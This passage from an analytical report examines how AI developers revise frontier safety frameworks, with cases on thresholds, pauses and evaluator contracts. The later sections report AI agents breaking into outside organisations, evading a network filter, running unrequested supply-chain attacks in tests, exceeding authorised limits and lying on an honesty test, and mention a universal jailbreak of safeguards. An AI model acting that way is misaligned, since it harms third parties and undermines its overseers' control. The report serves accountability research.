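One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. After three more model runs, Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any run had disagreed. No one else coded the documents independently, and Zhu had written the rules and knew the hypothesis. Using a model made by one of the companies under study may also have introduced bias, although the results are not flattering to Anthropic, which weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2.

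Zhu's coding of whether changes weakened or strengthened the frameworks seems fairly robust. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries and found shares of weakenings of 77 and 78 percent, compared with Zhu's 85 percent for the same sample. The overall share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out. It falls to 70 percent when changes that went in both directions, which Zhu's rule counts as weakenings, are excluded.

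The coding of announcements is less certain. The two models' agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partially announced. The re-examination lowered the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously a vague changelog is read.

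Zhu has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether 64 percent is unusual for a corporate policy. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study of how internet platforms notify users of policy changes, might eventually provide one. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the clauses that changed as a result. This would explain why many changes are silent, but not why weakenings are silent more often. Zhu thinks the gap fits an older idea in the study of organisations, that the rules they show outsiders differ from what they do. But changelog writers might also be keener to describe the new safeguards they worked on.

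### Scores and watchdogs

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve scored zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

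Each score also applies to only one version of a framework. The assessment quotes provisions from the Anthropic policy that version 3.0 replaced, so the 34 percent describes promises the company has since changed. When Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the project, Stelling and colleagues recorded which scores fell. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. Version 3.0 of its framework changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to find out who approved a decision.

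The Midas Project, a non-profit monitor, runs Watchtower, a log of edits to AI companies' policies that includes edits the companies did not announce. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sorts the failures the group has found into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. This kind of monitoring covers conduct as well as wording, and can catch a problem within days. But a log of failures can't show how common they are, because it doesn't count the promises companies kept. In an earlier project, The Midas Project (2025) checked all sixteen original Seoul signatories and found that most had not fulfilled every part of their promise.

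### Learning or backing down

Developers present their frameworks as open to revision. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". According to METR, Microsoft expects advances in testing to add some requirements and remove the need for others, and Magic may raise its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. Google DeepMind (2025) said that version 2.0 of its framework resulted from working with outside experts and applying the first version to Gemini 2.0.

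Developers have a good reason to revise their frameworks in general, because they had few tests to guide them when they wrote the first versions. For example, the second version of OpenAI's framework adds that a model derived from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This weakens the original commitment but may be sensible, since a compressed copy of a harmless model is unlikely to be dangerous. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the change or give a reason that readers could assess.

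If developers were only learning, one might expect them to find some early promises too weak and others too strict. The 75 percent figure is evidence against that explanation, but less than it first appears, for two reasons. A developer that discovers a new danger will often write a new commitment, which Zhu records as an addition. And if early promises were too ambitious because they were easy to make, an honest correction would mostly weaken them. Anyone relying on those promises would still lose protection, whatever the developer's reasons.

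Some changes have more to do with competitors than with new knowledge about a model. The second version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, such clauses lower the baseline for the rest. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

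Gallagher predicts that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones, but also cites Dean Ball's opposing view that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework shows that this convergence is not inevitable. But Ball's argument is stronger against detailed legislation than against independent review of the changes developers make to their own frameworks.

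### Do revisions follow test results?

Zhu records when each version appeared, but does not test whether developers weaken a commitment after learning that a model has reached the threshold that triggers it. This is the most important gap for comparing commitments made before and after a model's capabilities are known. If developers weaken commitments because a dangerous result has made them harder to keep, most of the weakened commitments should be ones whose thresholds have been reached or are close to being reached. The changes should be spread more evenly if developers are responding to general competition or tidying up their documents.

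Other researchers could test this using the coded data Zhu has released, which include the wording of each commitment before and after revision. They would first label each commitment with the danger it concerns, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set aside those that apply to all models. Someone who had not seen the coding would then list the dates when each developer reported that a model had reached a threshold, or that it could not rule this out. At each revision, a commitment would count as active if its threshold was already on the list, and dormant otherwise.

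The researchers could then compare active and dormant commitments within the same revision. Suppose a developer has 20 active commitments, tied to a biological threshold that its model has reached, and 20 dormant ones, tied to a cyber threshold that none of its models has approached. If it weakens 12 of the active commitments and 5 of the dormant ones, the rates are 60 and 25 percent. The same company made both sets of changes on the same day, so differences between companies or in the political climate can't explain the gap. Researchers could repeat this for each revision, then shuffle the active and dormant labels within revisions to see how often chance would produce a gap as large.

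A gap would still not prove that developers weakened active commitments to avoid the burden of keeping them, because developers also learn most about the safeguards they have had to use. What they learn should sometimes lead them to strengthen active commitments, so researchers should compare those changes too. Researchers could also check whether a developer changed a commitment and soon released a model that the old wording would have blocked. That would be stronger evidence of backing down, particularly if the new safeguards left the original danger in place.

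Timing is also hard to establish, because developers know their test results before they publish them and may rewrite a framework because they expect a particular result. Researchers could count a commitment as active from, say, three months before the public report, then check whether a longer or shorter period changes their findings. OpenAI's two versions are sixteen months apart, which is too long to link a change confidently to any one result. Anthropic's four new versions between April and July 2026 would show the timing much better, but Zhu has traced only the first in full. Even if every revision were coded, there would be only nineteen from seven developers, so researchers could probably detect a large effect but miss a modest one.

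## What developers did when a capability threshold came near or was reached

About a dozen episodes between 2024 and 2026 give some idea of what a developer does when its own model is about to trigger a commitment. Counts of revised clauses can't show this, but in these episodes the developers or their critics published enough to reconstruct what each company had promised and what it knew about its model.

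### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised stricter levels for more dangerous models. Until spring 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

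From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was safely below the threshold, instead of waiting for a fixed test to show that it was dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company must apply the stricter safety level when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, as Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Anthropic had not established that the model passed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, and it released the model under ASL-3 in May 2025.

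The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about these weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It put more than 100 security controls in place, and began requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

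Anthropic presented this as a precaution that let it refine the safeguards "before we needed them", and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But its own rule required ASL-3 if it could not rule out the danger, so Anthropic did what it had promised, and not obviously more. The provisional safeguards also lasted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, commits the company to maintaining or improving them whatever its competitors do.

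This is the best example of an advance commitment working. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into working products, other staff had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and the partners who sell Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

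However, Anthropic had done much of the work before it had the test results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards. In the worked example, such preparation reduces the developer's loss of 100 from complying once it knows its model is dangerous. An early promise that prompts such preparation can help even if the developer would never have accepted the full loss. The case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the classifiers had been a year from completion.

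### Changes just before the launch

Anthropic also loosened two related promises in the weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of ASL-4 dangers, by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the launch. Anthropic explained in its changelog that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

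When Lovely asked about the missing definition, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to later versions. The company then added that it did have capability thresholds for ASL-4, which was true, but it had not published the detailed warning tests. Lovely objected that Anthropic had changed the promise without making this clear in its main version history. The spokesperson replied that the company could not rewrite the policy at will, because the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both points are fair, but the board's approval is not outside consent, because the board is part of the company that made the promise.

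The other change concerned theft by employees. In early 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves the company had to guard against. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, including those with no link to a state. The wider exclusion covers employees with access to systems that process model weights, who may be a large share of the technical staff.

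Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of novices getting hold of an unguarded model, which it thought they were more likely to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. It reasoned that employees added little to this risk because few of them could steal the weights. At a separate threshold, for models that could automate AI research, Anthropic saw the main danger as the model sabotaging the company's work, which does not require theft.

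This argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for AI research, because a rival or a hostile government would have good reason to steal a model that speeds up research. Hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not protect against its own staff may be less protected against outsiders.

The timing is harder to defend. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the company had little reason to change that standard eight days before having to apply it. Anthropic may have met it through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, but outsiders cannot tell. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard meant, with some thinking it required protection even against technical employees with authorised access to the weights. He calls that unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. In the discussion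 under his article, Lovely called the change a more significant retreat than the missing definition of ASL-4.

Anthropic had loosened another trigger the previous October. Under the 2023 policy, a model able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help would automatically have required ASL-3. The company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not need ASL-3. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits to finishing one round of tests three days late, a delay that hardly mattered. After breaking this rule, the company relaxed it, extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush.

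### Clauses about competitors

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model rated "High" in a dangerous area unless safeguards brought the rating down. In February 2025, it warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That April, it gave itself more flexibility by adding its competitor clause in the framework's second version. In July, for the first time, it treated a product as High in biology and had to apply its stricter safeguards.

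The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause much narrower than a general right to match rivals, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

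Anthropic's equivalent provision became broader over time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was likely to be imminent, and AI itself would help to prevent the catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

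A developer using either clause needs to know how well its rivals protect their models. It can test a rival's public product, but it can't easily inspect the rival's security or what its staff do with unreleased models. With so little information, a company under pressure to release can sincerely believe that its competitors are careless.

### Disputed triggers

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts by itself, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

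The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about which safeguards OpenAI had to add once a model reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, once a model reached High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI treated this coding model as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that OpenAI announces at the start of its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

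OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. The Midas Project considers this an evasion of the rules. Gallagher adds that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

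OpenAI's version would make some sense as policy, because a model that finds flaws in software but can't work alone for long has fewer chances to misuse that skill. But if safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure, a developer can keep releasing models without them indefinitely. Although OpenAI had acted on uncertainty about the model's cyber skills, it treated uncertainty about whether the model could work alone for long as a reason not to act. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

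Google's dispute was about when it had to test again. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been using a new model, which would mean that the existing evaluations described a different model from the one people were using.

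### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version to promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The promise left the safeguards for the most advanced models largely undefined, though Anthropic's staff generally understood that they would have to protect the weights from state-backed attackers.

No Anthropic model had officially reached those higher thresholds, but Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. He writes that he saw no plausible way to build the safeguards in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that meeting one security standard, designed to stop the most capable governments,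 is "currently not possible".

One lower threshold was already close. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain publicly how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier.

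Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold. The new one applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously used this definition for the next level up. In April the company clarified that the model must be able to double the rate of AI progress itself, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. It said this did not significantly change the policy, but it chose the reading that is harder for a model to meet. Anthropic replaced some of what it had removed with a requirement to publish regular reports on the risks of all its public models, whether or not they cross a threshold.

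With version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could neither show that a model was safe nor persuade others that it was dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial of biological risks, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safeguards were too hard for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

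An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

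If Anthropic and one careless rival both developed such a model, Anthropic would have no significant lead and its rival would not have contained the risk, so neither condition for delay would apply. Anthropic would still have to try to match any better safeguard that it could build at similar cost. People worried about AI safety describe this kind of race most often. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

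Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. He thinks the old policy was badly designed. Gallagher quotes him as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. This pressure resembles the ratchet effect, in which a firm hides its ability because revealing it would bring harder demands. Karnofsky says he was not responding to high risks from current models or to a recent realisation that regulation was unlikely. Kaplan's explanation to TIME put more emphasis on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

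Critics objected to the company's past assurances as much as to the new terms. Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments.

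Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have to argue that its model added little to the danger, even if that was untrue. They would rather Anthropic admitted its limits openly, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

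The worked example helps to explain why a company might change its terms before any test result forces it to. Suppose the developer gains 30 from its promise for each new model but loses 100 if it has to delay a dangerous one. Keeping the promise is worthwhile while the chance that the next model is dangerous is below 30 percent. If the developer comes to think this chance is 50 percent, it expects to lose 20 on balance by keeping the promise, so it will want to change the terms before it has tested anything. The commitment can therefore fail even if the trigger never occurs. Changing the terms early also attracts less anger, because critics cannot point to a dangerous model that the company released in breach of its promise.

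Anthropic fears a race in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace. Its new policy says this race "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic did discard its commitment to pause, but contrary to their prediction, it kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could afford.

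### Releasing a model without all its abilities

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute considered it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's promise to safeguard models with High cyber abilities therefore mattered more than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous cyber requests from ordinary users and allowed such requests only from people it had vetted.

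The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a whole range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but nobody independent could confirm it. Shakeel Hashim, the article's writer, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

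Anthropic had kept its own model with similar cyber skills, Mythos, from the general public and given access only to selected organisations. It gave up immediate sales to the public, although none of its published promises set a threshold that required this. Its old policy had listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 had removed even that about two months earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the approach "incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. Transformer also reported a leak involving Mythos that week, which it took as evidence that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect such a model.

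GPT-6 Astra was a test of a stronger commitment. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet the required standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model, about seven months after first treating a model as High in cybersecurity.

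Two days later, OpenAI began to release Astra. It gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Pausing some of the work would satisfy a promise to halt development only if the work that continued already met the required standard, and OpenAI itself decided whether it did.

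The UK institute's later results show how much depends on the safeguards. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the filters were off, these tests cannot show how well the filters work.

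### Pauses that nobody had promised

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

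Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes these events, though the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional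 safeguards, which it will judge for itself.

By the end of September, OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest example of a developer giving up a planned release over a safety problem. But a framework based on capabilities could have missed this problem, which was in the model's behaviour, because a model may be no more capable than its predecessor and still be worse at following limits.

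Both companies made these decisions after seeing the danger, and both gave up time they could have used to compete. The steps were either brief or had no set end date, and the companies chose the terms. Neither had promised in advance to take these particular steps, so neither would have broken its word by carrying on.

### Classifying the cases

The table lists a case as "exceeded" if the developer held back more than its published framework is known to have required. "At the trigger" includes changes made within days of a release.

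| Case | Date | What the developer did | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models that can copy and sustain themselves | Oct 2024 | Replaced automatic safeguards with more testing | Loosened before the trigger |
| Anthropic: tests for ASL-4 | Mar 2025 | Dropped the promise to define them before ASL-3 | Loosened before the trigger |
| OpenAI: competitor clause | Apr 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust requirements if a rival was lax | Loosened before the trigger |
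| Anthropic: theft by insiders | May 2025 | Narrowed ASL-3 security eight days before the launch | Loosened at the trigger |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Applied ASL-3 when it could not rule out the danger | Kept, under the narrower standard |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 | Aug 2025 | Exempted a coding model from its honesty limit | Reinterpreted at the trigger |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | Made misalignment safeguards depend on a second ability | Reinterpreted at the trigger; OpenAI says it clarified its intent |
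| Google: Deep Think | Feb 2026 | Relied on published evaluations of an earlier model | Reinterpreted at the trigger, if Gallagher is right about the model |
| Anthropic: automating entry-level research | Feb 2026 | Replaced the threshold with a higher one | Loosened before the trigger |
| Anthropic: promise to pause | Feb 2026 | Made delay depend on its competitors | Loosened before the trigger |
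| Anthropic: Mythos | Apr 2026 | Kept it from the general public | Exceeded |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | Restricted its cyber use | Kept, on OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Aug–Sep 2026 | Paused some work, then released it with restrictions | Kept, on OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: training pauses | Jul–Sep 2026 | Stopped some training and testing after incidents | Exceeded |
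| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Sep 2026 | Shelved a planned release | Exceeded |

In the three cases where a developer kept its promise, it could do so by adding filters and restrictions to a product that it still released. Developers loosened promises that included the most demanding one, to stop work altogether. No case clearly shows a developer keeping a finished model off the market because a published threshold required it.

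These cases are well known and probably not typical. Companies attract little attention when they quietly apply a promised safeguard or quietly decide that a worrying test result doesn't count. Eight of the fifteen rows concern Anthropic, partly because it made detailed promises and explained many of its changes. A developer that had promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would have given its critics almost nothing to put in the table. The rows also overlap, since three describe parts of a single launch and two come from the same revision.

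Most of the "exceeded" cases followed incidents that also gave the companies selfish reasons to stop, so they may not show that developers behave better once they have seen a danger than when they are following earlier promises. After its agents attacked another business, OpenAI risked investigations, further attacks and the loss of customers if it changed nothing. In the worked example, an incident could add 150 to the developer's loss from going ahead, which is more than the 100 it would lose by delaying. A company that has found a danger in private testing faces much less of this pressure.

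Incidents do not explain everything. Anthropic restricted Mythos before the summer's break-ins came to light, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the company's decision, announced in November, to postpone its next training run. The frameworks may also have made the pauses easier, by giving companies staff who look for dangers and managers used to acting on what they find. The best case for separating the influence of frameworks from that of incidents would be a developer that reached a threshold without any public incident, when keeping its promise meant losing months of sales. Claude Opus 4 meets only the first condition, because Anthropic had its safeguards ready in time.

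## Agreements between developers and external evaluators

A developer can rewrite its safety framework alone, but it needs an external evaluator's consent to change their contract. The contract determines what the evaluator can examine and how much the public will learn from the evaluation. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised evaluators generous terms, then negotiated the details in private, so outsiders can compare the agreements with the promises.

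The first formal agreements were with governments. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each made a voluntary agreement to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its full attack worked about half the time.

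OpenAI had good reason to welcome this help. Customers would have blamed it for a break-in, and fixing a security flaw usually costs far less than delaying a launch. The example shows that developers will cooperate with outsiders who improve their products, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat an evaluator whose findings could stop a release.

### Approval before publication

Private evaluators often needed permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with them. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. One excerpt lets an evaluator publish its work for non-commercial purposes if OpenAI has approved it in writing and it reveals nothing confidential without OpenAI's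 advance permission.

The definition of confidential information covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, the model's outputs, and whatever the evaluator created by using the model. If an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, for example, the finding stays confidential if OpenAI keeps the model for its own staff. Once OpenAI releases the model, the finding is no longer confidential on these grounds, though the evaluator still needs approval to publish it. The public would therefore learn least about models used only inside the company, although METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

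Another, less restrictive excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on publicly released versions without approval. But a developer can replace a model several times in two years. The contract terms were also confidential, so outsiders could not judge an evaluator's independence until OpenAI chose to publish these excerpts.

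A right to approve a report is stronger than a right to redact it, because the developer can block the report by not answering. With only a redaction right, the developer has to choose what to remove, and readers will know that something is missing if the evaluator is allowed to disclose the gaps.

As recently as June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its account. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, and communications staff may help, but the usual job of communications staff is to protect the company's image.

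Anthropic had meanwhile given METR more access. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in March 2026 it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. That June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Some developers were therefore already giving evaluators more access before that summer's incidents.

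### The September pledges

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. The evaluators got better access by asking for it, but OpenAI could have refused.

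On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. A few days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

OpenAI also said that month that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. This is sensible for an ordinary test, but it was already narrower than Altman's pledge. An assessor with a fixed scope who notices something odd in one system may have to ask before following it into another, whereas an employee can often follow it without asking.

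On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

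### Five minimum conditions

Evaluators proposed some of those standards the same day in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Reuters later put the number above 200. A report by The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, presents the letter as a reply to the two chief executives.

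The first condition is independence. A developer should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The evaluators should have full editorial control. The second condition is that developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

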